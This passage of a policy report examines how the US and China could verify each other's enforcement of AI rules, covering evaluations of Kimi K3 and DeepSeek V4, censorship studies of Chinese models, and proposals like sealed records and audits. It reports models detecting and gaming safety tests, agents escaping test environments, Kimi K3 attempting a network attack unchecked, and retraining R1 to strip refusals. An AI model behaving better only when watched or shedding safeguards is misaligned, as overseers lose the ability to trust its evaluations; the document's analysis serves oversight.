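| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | V4 Pro: 90% | 96% |
| Taking full control of a browser component through a known flaw (ExploitBench) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average |
| Attacking a simulated company network (The Last Ones) | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps on average | 28.5 of 32 |

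CAISI also combines scores into a single scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack.

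The most useful finding for Washington was that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into the simulated network. Moonshot does not seem to have broken a Chinese rule here, since the filing standard sets no pass rate for helping with cyberattacks. If the company's next model refused the same tasks, American testers would notice, but they would have to guess whether an official had asked for the change.

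### Political censorship as a trace of enforcement

Chinese rules are most specific about politics. A company that only wanted to please its users would have little reason to refuse a question about a jailed dissident, so political refusals are a good place to look for the state's influence.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and the Chinese model BaiChuan 60%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

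These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese models learn partly from a Chinese internet that is already heavily censored. If that explained everything, the refusals should depend mostly on the language of the question, but Pan and Xu found that whether they asked in Chinese or English mattered much less than where the developer was based. If Chinese models were just less capable, they should also have refused many harmless questions, but the gap shrank sharply on the 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused only 10%, which fits the regulatory explanation, although its academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

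*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) used a more controlled design. It tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and the versions of each request differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the English versions.

| Developer's country | Activity set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
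|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A generally cautious model would refuse the same request at about the same rate whichever country it was set in. Kimi wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels. American models are also more cautious about requests set in China, by about 23 percentage points, but the gap for Chinese models is about 62 points. Whatever makes American models more cautious about China would leave about 39 points of the Chinese models' gap unexplained.

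The pattern also resembles older censorship of Chinese social media, where research has found that censors tolerate much criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people organise. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused 24% of requests to express support for the government and 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of it. A company worried only about offending officials would have little reason to refuse the second kind.

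The same study is much weaker as a comparison of countries. The researchers tested whether Chinese models were especially strict about political requests, compared with other harmful requests. Chance alone could have produced a gap as large as the one they found about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The researchers do not attribute any of their results to regulation.

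### Filters around the model

A developer can restrict a model by training it to avoid a subject, which changes its parameters, or by running filters around it on the company's servers. If the model can be downloaded, the file contains only the first kind of restriction. Comparing the file with the hosted service can therefore show how much filtering the company added.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five hosted services: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to the services, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the data passing between the services and their own computers. They found filters that acted when a question arrived, during web searches and as the answer came out. Four of the five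 services blocked questions very consistently, but the filters on answers were erratic. Some services sent the user's computer nearly complete answers that the browser never displayed.

When a service writes an answer and then withdraws it, the model's ignorance can't be the reason. Somebody at the company decided which answers users should not see and paid for software to remove them. An outside tester can't tell from the filters whether that person was following an official order or trying to avoid one. But if a company censors itself because it expects punishment, that is also evidence that the rules have an effect.

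In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the open weights of DeepSeek's R1 themselves and found that the model was still censored, so the restrictions did not come only from filters. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was barely censored when they ran it locally but strictly censored online. An American who tested only the downloaded QwQ file could have wrongly concluded that Alibaba was ignoring the content rules, which it was applying on its servers. Because R1's restrictions were in its weights, they also applied to foreigners who ran the model on their own computers outside China.

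Counting refusals can also mislead. A public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China made R1 refuse often, but OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 83% of them too, because many were requests that any company would consider harmful. Naseh and colleagues therefore assembled about 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 refused only 2.7% of these and gave stock answers favourable to the Chinese government to the rest, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a subtler form of censorship, in which R1 raised sensitive points in its visible reasoning but left them out of its final answer.

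Agreement with the Communist Party is weaker evidence of censorship than refusal to answer. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, as one would expect from a company that censors mainly for its home audience. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which no Chinese regulator supervises, also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese state media in the training data probably account for some of that difference.

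CAISI announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate party narratives as American ones, but the absolute difference is less dramatic. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, did so in 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. The experiments with place names and the withdrawn answers are together much better evidence that China's content rules affect what its models say.

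### What a censored model may still do

Evidence that companies obey the political rules does not show that they guard against catastrophe. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was one of the models that refused to help organise petitions in China. Within a week of the release of its successor, Kimi K3, British and American testers saw the new model attempt a network attack, and no safeguard stopped it. Moonshot evidently knows how to make a model refuse, but as far as the published rules show, it had no legal reason to block network attacks comparable to its reason for blocking help with petitions.

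Censorship can look like safety in some tests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily models help with propaganda, and models from two Chinese laboratories seemed careful. The researchers then tried 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as claims about the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of the two laboratories' apparent caution turned out to be political censorship. Ten of the 19 models tested treated these claims much like any other political topic, and Claude Opus 5 helped with them 83% of the time, compared with 70% for harmless political claims.

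Even genuinely safe behaviour in a Chinese model might not come from Chinese rules. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). This method, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. A Chinese model trained this way might also learn some of the American model's refusals, and a US tester could mistakenly credit China's internet regulator, the CAC, with them.

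Models can also detect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never detecting tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a statement that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves better when it identifies a likely test will look safer than it is. This is a bigger problem for tests of deception or misuse than for political questions, since a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen during a test will presumably refuse its ordinary users too.

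An open-weight model's good result on a safety test may not last. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups retrained R1 to answer questions it had previously refused to answer, while keeping its reasoning ability. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could try to remove a model's other refusals the same way. An open-weight model's capabilities therefore matter more to a foreign government than its refusals at release.

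### What testers in China can reach

Chinese institutes test American models as well. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk analysis in July 2025 that covered both countries' models. Its researchers sorted dangers into green, yellow and red zones and found no model in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards. In November 2025 the Beijing organisation Concordia AI began publishing risk scores for Chinese, American and European models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

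These projects show Washington that Chinese experts can run such tests and are willing to report the results. But neither organisation is a regulator, and the results do not show that a Chinese company would have to hold back a model that scored badly. The 2025 results are also already old. In the Shanghai study, no model had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks, and a year later Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack.

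Chinese testers face obstacles that American ones mostly do not. They can download a few American models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama, but the strongest American models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, which would have cut off a Chinese researcher at a British university as well as one in Shanghai.

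Some people in China reach American models through relay websites, but a relay's owner could secretly substitute a cheaper model, so a test run this way would be unreliable. Testing can also look like an attempt to copy a model, since either might involve sending an American company tens of thousands of difficult questions in a week. The company would have good reason to close the account in either case, and a Chinese developer could use a safety test as cover for copying.

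A Chinese institute with a paid account would see only the version offered to customers. For their comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. An outsider who asked a public version to attack a network and got a refusal could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or had been kept from using it. So Beijing can get some idea of how well American safeguards work, but will probably underestimate what the models can do without them. Washington, by contrast, can remove the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

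Tests could occasionally show that an American company had broken a promise. If the company promised in its framework that a model would refuse to help with biological weapons, and Chinese testers repeatedly got such help, California would have a case to investigate. The testers would first have to publish the result or file it through Cal OES's website, and either step might teach others how to get the same help.

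### Models that nobody outside can test

CAISI's eight-month gap is between the best models that each country has publicly released, and it does not account for unreleased models inside the laboratories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used experimental models, so no foreign test of OpenAI's products could have predicted what they would do. CAISI likewise could not test a Chinese developer's strongest model if the developer kept it to itself. If companies on either side began holding back their best models for safety reasons, the other side's tests would cover fewer and fewer of the models that mattered.

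A company can change a hosted model overnight without telling anyone, so two testers who disagree about it may each have been right when they ran their tests. A copy of an open-weight model does not change, and testers can calculate a short digital fingerprint to confirm that they have the same one. But a finding about that copy may not hold for the service that Chinese users open on their phones, which is what companies file with the CAC.

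Testers learn less about a model when they cannot run its weights themselves, as the Kimi K3 evaluation shows. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported on 23 July, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark and was less certain than those for other models.

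### Whose results the other side would believe

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it proved "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also works with the companies whose products performed better. Even if every number was right, a reader in Beijing could reasonably treat the evaluation as marketing.

Chinese editors already give such warnings. In September, the Chinese current-affairs magazine 文化纵横 (2026) published a translation of a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the introduction, the editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact. The report proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. Publishing that quickly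 would make the assessments more useful to American buyers but less convincing to Chinese readers, who would suspect that the conclusions had been written in advance.

Other American claims are impossible for outsiders to check. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which has a classified annex, warned in November that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The warning may be true, but a Chinese developer cannot answer it if ordinary tests cannot confirm it.

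CAISI's V4 evaluation is more persuasive because anyone can download the model and repeat the public benchmarks. But two of the tests on which V4 fell furthest behind, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use questions that are not public. Evaluators have a good reason to keep questions private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the institute, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests. (The extra letter comes from the institute's recent renaming.) Secrecy keeps Chinese developers' models from learning the questions, but it also gives the developers grounds to reject the result. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves after retiring them.

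Britain's institute took part in the Kimi K3 test, so the result does not depend on the US government alone. But Beijing would probably not treat Britain's role as independent confirmation, because Britain is a close American ally, ran the test jointly with the US government, and published one set of findings with it. Britain's institute could in principle act as a third party, and its results would be more convincing if it tested the best American and Chinese models without Washington and showed both governments the raw scores. The same test by a country on good terms with both, such as Singapore, would also be more convincing, if the companies gave it enough access.

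When anyone can reproduce a result, trusting it depends less on who produced it. Pan and Xu published all 145 of their questions and their data, so a sceptic in either country can repeat the test. Beijing also has little reason to dispute the results, because its own regulations require companies to restrict political content. The arguments will be about hacking and weapons, where a good score can alarm a rival and a bad one can embarrass a company. The two governments could start by running the same public tests on gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both already have, and comparing their scores.

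## Official talks and proposals for checkable records

Comparing test scores would require officials on both sides to want to know the results. Much of what senior people in Washington and Beijing say about each other's AI rules suggests they have not looked at the available evidence. New records can help only where evidence is missing.

### What each side says about the other

In a CBS interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, broadcast on 8 November, President Trump said that China has no guardrails. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he also said that he would work with Democrats on AI safety and did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. When Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump answered that in China whatever President Xi says is law, and that his own power was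 strong but not quite at that level.

Trump therefore seems to accept that Beijing could stop a Chinese company if it wanted to. But taken literally, his claim that China has no restrictions is wrong, as the CAC's lists and its action against ByteDance show.

The evidence against Trump's literal claim was public, and much of it was in English. His own Treasury secretary had held a first round of AI talks with Chinese officials in September. A longer list on the CAC's website would probably not have changed what he said, because he was arguing that American rules could let China win the race, and that argument is stronger if China has no rules.

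Chinese commentary ignores American rules in a similar way. Li Yan (2026), in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* ("The Washington meeting sketches a new outline for China–US coexistence on AI"), calls the competition a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will pause alone, for fear of losing ground in computing, military AI and industrial standards. Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that Western analysts usually link to the Ministry of State Security. The article describes AI agents escaping their test environments but mentions no American AI law. Li criticizes countries that use core technology as a bargaining chip and stretch the idea of national security to cut supply chains, presumably a reference to American export controls.

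China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), published on 1 October, follows the same pattern. It expresses hope that the new dialogue will reduce misjudgement and warns against building technology and trade barriers, but does not mention that California requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks.

Trump's public statements give Beijing little reason to look more closely at American enforcement. After the September summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates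 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Three days earlier, California had sued OpenAI, following up on its September subpoena. An official in Beijing who relied on Trump's speeches would underestimate American enforcement about as much as Trump underestimates China's.

The United States and China can each find evidence that the other has AI rules, and the trouble is mostly that their top leaders don't use it. An embassy cable or a good briefing could fix that, if leaders wanted to hear it. A better briefing could not supply the missing evidence on whether regulators make companies deal with the gravest dangers, because a rival cannot get refused filings, private instructions to Chinese laboratories, or the summaries that American companies send to Cal OES.

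### What the governments agreed in September

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and never met again in that format, according to *落實元首共識* (2026) in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks.

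Trade negotiators are handling the talks this time. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue as part of their trade consultations of 20–23 September and had already held a first session.

The leaders then confirmed the arrangement. The White House gave the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's lines on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

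| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November (Xinhua); before the end of November (commerce ministry) |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

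The texts match closely. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two names may cover the same things, though the governments may apply them differently in practice. Chinese officials, whose campaigns have mostly targeted harmful content, might consider a wave of faked videos an AI-related incident, and an American official might not call it a super intelligence incident. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, points out that the governments have not settled when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each would tell the other.

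Neither text mentions rules, testing or enforcement. Each government could comply with the agreement without revealing whether it had ever made a company change anything.

Another difficulty is that the dialogue is now part of the trade negotiations, where it would be easiest to propose that China offer more safety in exchange for looser controls on chips. Sheehan argued in July that the dialogue must not become a place for such an exchange, because nobody does serious safety work as a half-hearted concession. He thought the Americans should walk out if that was all the Chinese side wanted. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remains open. If Beijing announced on the day Washington relaxed a chip rule that it had refused a dangerous model, the refusal would be much weaker evidence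 of strict regulation than one announced for no reward.

Another practical objection is that neither He nor Bessent runs a body that enforces AI rules. The CAC could send staff to answer questions about filing, but Bessent could not do the same for SB 53, a California law. California cannot make treaties, but it signs informal agreements with foreign governments. In October 2023 Governor Newsom signed one on climate with China's National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that reportedly sent officials into Chinese AI laboratories this year. California and China therefore already have a contact through which they could explain their AI rules to each other, if both wanted to.

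### What a dialogue could reveal

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose most fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

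Washington could learn from an exchange like this whether Chinese officials know how to test for dangers that the published filing standard leaves out. The exchange would not show that any company has to pass those tests. The United States has no compulsory federal tests either, since developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily.

Sheehan accepts this limit. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the talks help each do it better. He writes that the talks should build confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk, which does not require confidence in its intentions. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough if the technology develops badly.

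Sheehan also sees a danger in the talks themselves, since learning how to test a model for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. As a rule of thumb, he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where sharing technical details is too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing. In *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief on unofficial talks, Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers what participants can discuss about advanced AI risks without leaking sensitive information.

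Questions about enforcement are some of the safest by that standard, because truthful answers would not help anyone build a model. An American delegate could ask how many filing applications the CAC refused last year, who in China can order a laboratory to delay a release, and when somebody last did. The answers would also give Washington something to look for. If a Chinese official said that the government had held back a laboratory's model in the spring, analysts could check whether any leading laboratory had paused its releases around then.

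Questions about a known case would be better still, because the side asking already has some of the facts. British and American testers found in July that Kimi K3 would try to break into a simulated network. American delegates could ask whether Chinese officials had run a similar test before Moonshot released the model, what they found, and what they told the company. Chinese delegates could ask what Cal OES had heard from OpenAI before 20 July. An official who bluffed would risk contradicting evidence the other side already had, which is not a danger with a vague promise to take cyber risks seriously.

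The American side would find some of these questions awkward. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. The two countries' regulatory systems differ most on this topic. China can describe an approval that companies must obtain, while Bessent could describe only voluntary testing and state laws that make companies publish their own assessments.

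Trump has also limited what his officials can offer. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News. He was probably thinking of technology, but the remark might make an American official hesitate to explain a testing method.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Public accounts of the November meeting contain little about any of this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua's account was broader, quoting Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

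The difference affects how easily anyone could later check the promise. A ban on autonomous military action is fairly specific, although "major" is open to interpretation. Keeping AI under human control could mean almost anything, from nuclear command to chatbots. The new statement, as Bessent describes it, goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns armed forces, which neither California's law nor China's 2023 measures regulate, and neither side can learn from it how the other treats its AI companies.

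It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange. The Korea Times took the White House's wording to refer to that meeting, while the Chinese commerce ministry had described a dialogue under He and Bessent. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. If officials held a separate session, they could help outsiders by publishing its date, the agencies present and the subjects discussed. The 2024 talks ended after one meeting, and an analyst can learn something just from whether the same agencies keep attending.

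### What an incident alert could reveal

Lee and Hedlin, whose article described the visits to Chinese laboratories, argue that companies do not yet give their own governments the information an incident channel would carry. If they are right, even a working channel could have no information to carry.

The summer's incidents, which OpenAI did not have to report to California, support them on the American side. China's reporting rules have a similar gap when a model escapes its test environment but damages nothing. Li Yan wants the two governments to build mechanisms for risk warnings and incident notification and to agree on red lines for dangerous conduct. This would at least establish what each government has to collect at home.

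Alerts about incidents a government had already noticed would be the most useful for judging another country's enforcement. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's network on a Monday and the hospital's staff detected them. If Beijing sent an alert on Wednesday, Washington would have good evidence that the laboratory had told its government and that the government had acted on the report. If no alert came, Washington would know that China's reporting system had failed somewhere or that Beijing had decided to keep quiet. The time between the intrusion and the alert would be a measure of China's reporting system that China could not easily fake.

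The same test does not work for incidents that stay inside a laboratory, because the receiving government has nothing to compare an alert with. A lack of alerts about such incidents would be nearly useless as evidence.

Governments also have reasons not to use an honest channel. Sending an alert admits fault, may expose a favoured company to lawsuits, and reveals what the company's models can do. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. To make alerts easier to send, the two governments could agree in writing that an alert is not an admission of responsibility and limit its contents to what a victim needs.

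### Publishing refusals and penalties

The easiest new record to produce would be a regular table of what regulators did. When the CAC publishes its list of approved services every two months, it could also report how many applications it received, how many it sent back for changes, and how many it refused for each kind of risk. It could describe a few cases without names, such as a text model in Guangdong returned to its developer because it wrote working attack code. California's Attorney General could publish how many developers he asked for unredacted documents and how many of them then changed their frameworks.

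This would reveal almost nothing useful to a rival laboratory. It would make regulators somewhat uncomfortable, because a low number of refusals would make them look lax and a high number would make the country's companies look dangerous. California also has few large developers, so any figure above zero would start guesses about who was under investigation. That matters less than it might seem, because the state itself named OpenAI when it announced the September subpoena, weeks before it sued the company.

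A regulator can make up the numbers it publishes. Outsiders could check that applications equalled the sum of approvals, refusals and pending cases over time, but a careful official could invent figures that added up. Publishing company names would help much more, because the company, its staff and its competitors would know whether the regulator's account was true. A regulator that worried about embarrassing a company or revealing an unrepaired flaw could publish the name a year later.

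Stock exchange disclosures might provide a second source on some Chinese developers. MiniMax and Z.ai both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and companies listed there must promptly tell investors about events likely to move the share price. A refusal that kept MiniMax's main product off the market would probably qualify. If a company announced a refusal in the same month that the CAC's table showed a refused chatbot, the two records would support each other. Hong Kong's authorities ultimately answer to Beijing, so a suspicious reader would not treat the two records as fully independent, but investors who lost money on a concealed refusal would have reason to complain.

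### Auditors whom both sides accept

An outside auditor could read the files that neither government will publish, and report only a conclusion. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and California is building a register of AI auditors. A foreign government might not believe an auditor who depends on the other country for a licence.

The two countries have already fought over access to audit records. For years, Beijing stopped American inspectors from examining the work of Chinese audit firms whose clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would expel those clients from American exchanges if China kept blocking the inspections. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They chose which files to examine,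 and the board announced in December that it had received complete access.

Beijing had previously called such files a matter of national security, so the episode is strong evidence that it can drop its objections to foreign inspection. But it did so because Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors, and an AI agreement would need a comparable penalty for refusing. Washington could, for example, let Chinese companies sell AI services to American hospitals or banks only if an auditor it recognised had seen their filing records. China could ask the same of American companies that want to offer AI in China, as Apple does.

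An AI audit puts more secrets at risk than a financial audit does. An auditor who examines a company's tests for hacking ability learns which attacks the model can carry out, and may work for a competitor next year. AI auditors also lack an agreed standard. Accountants in Shanghai and Chicago mostly agree on what revenue is, but two competent AI auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. An audit would therefore be most convincing on narrow facts, such as whether the regulator tested a particular model before approving it, and on what date.

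### Shared test sets

Officials could agree on a set of tests, run them on their own country's models, and publish the scores. The other side could download the open-weight models and repeat the tests, which would check the regulator's scores as well as the models. If the CAC published scores for ten Chinese open-weight models and American testers got nearly the same results on all ten, Washington would have some reason to believe the CAC's score for an eleventh model that American testers could not download.

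That reason is limited, because the CAC would know which models foreigners could check, and could report honestly on those while inflating the scores of the rest. The inference would be stronger if companies sometimes released a model's weights months after the CAC had published its score, since the CAC could not be sure in advance which scores foreigners would be able to check.

Test questions about biological weapons could help someone make one, so the two sides could share only milder tests. For hacking, they could use software flaws that everyone has already fixed. Developers might train their models on the shared questions, which would raise scores on knowledge tests and make the models look more dangerous than they are. They might also train models to refuse only those questions. Writing new questions every few months would reduce both problems but would take a lot of work from people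 with scarce skills.

Even an accurate score is evidence about enforcement only if a rule depends on it. China could, for example, publish a rule requiring CAC review of any model that can take over a simulated network. If American testers then found that a newly released model could do this, they could ask for proof of the review. Without such a rule, they would learn only that the model was good at hacking.

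### Sealed records

A government could also commit itself to a record now and show it later. Software can turn any file into a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anybody alters a single letter of the file. If the CAC published the fingerprint of each service's assessment file next to that service on its list, it could not rewrite the file afterwards without detection. It would need to add a long random number to each file first. Otherwise a rival could discover a short record, such as "passed, 93%", by computing the fingerprints of guesses until one matched.

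The rival could then challenge a few entries a year, and the CAC would open those files to the other government or to a neutral expert. If a share p of the files are false and the challenger picks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false file is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Files challenged | 10% of files false | 30% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | over 99% |
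| 20 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Five challenges would therefore almost certainly expose widespread fabrication, and could help reach the detection rate that mutual restraint needs. The table's figures hold only if experts recognise every false file they read. If they recognised only half, five challenges would have about a 23% chance of exposing fabrication when 10% of files are false.

That assumption is the weak point, because the fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the file since its publication. An official could have written a false test result before publishing it. A challenger could reduce this risk by choosing a service built on an open-weight model, rerunning the recorded test questions and comparing the scores. Inventing more than a thousand detailed files that would all pass this check would take so much work that running the tests might be easier.

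The CAC would find it hard to show some of the contents of its files, which include companies' internal documents and lists of blocked keywords that would embarrass China abroad. It could seal each part of a file separately and reveal only the score sheet, the date and the name of the office responsible. A regulator could still go easy on a favoured laboratory by never creating a file on it. The public list makes this harder for services that have gone through filing, because each entry should have a fingerprint, but it does not cover models that laboratories keep to themselves.

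The same method would suit California. SB 53 already requires companies that redact a document to keep the full text for five years. If they also had to publish a fingerprint of the full text beside the redacted version, a court or an auditor could later check whether the company had rewritten it after an accident. This would reveal nothing to a rival and take companies a few minutes. It would not reassure Beijing much by itself, since an American court would still decide whether to open the file.

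### Chips and data centres

Most research on verifying AI agreements starts from the computing hardware, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually use enough of these together to confirm whether a rival was following agreed rules on large-scale AI, without seeing its secrets.

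Monitoring would reveal a country's computing capacity, which both sides consider strategic, and the devices themselves would arouse suspicion. In July 2025, shortly after American lawmakers proposed location checks on exported chips, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained hidden functions for tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that they did, but the episode suggests that Beijing would distrust an American proposal to put monitors in Chinese data centres.

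Hardware monitoring could help Beijing work out which American developers have crossed the computing threshold in SB 53 and are therefore subject to the law, but it could not show whether anyone had made them obey it. Even a successful order to stop training a dangerous model might go undetected, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers and the data center would use about as much electricity as before.

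### Why enforcement is harder to check than a treaty limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are the type of chip used to train AI), a July 2026 paper, explicitly leaves out how each country would verify the other's domestic enforcement. This is reasonable because verifying enforcement is a different problem from verifying a limit.

A treaty limit gives inspectors something specific to check. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors could pick a missile, count the warheads on it and compare the count with the number the other country had declared. Both governments had agreed on the definitions, the missiles belonged to the state, and a count above the declared number would have been a discrepancy regardless of who was at fault.

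Officials enforce rules repeatedly and with discretion, so an observer can learn little from one unlabelled Chinese image or one broken promise by an American company without knowing how often such cases occur and how officials respond. Similarly, seeing one speeding car or an empty road does not show whether the police enforce the speed limit. An observer would have to know how many cars broke the limit, how many drivers the police caught and what happened to them.

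Each country also sets the rules its rival would check it against. China can revise its filing test and California can amend SB 53 without asking anyone abroad, so conduct that a rival had counted as a breach may become legal. Neither country has promised the other that it will enforce these rules, so neither has a right to inspect the other's enforcement. If an American inspector found that the CAC had ignored a violation, China would have failed to enforce its own law but would owe the United States no explanation.

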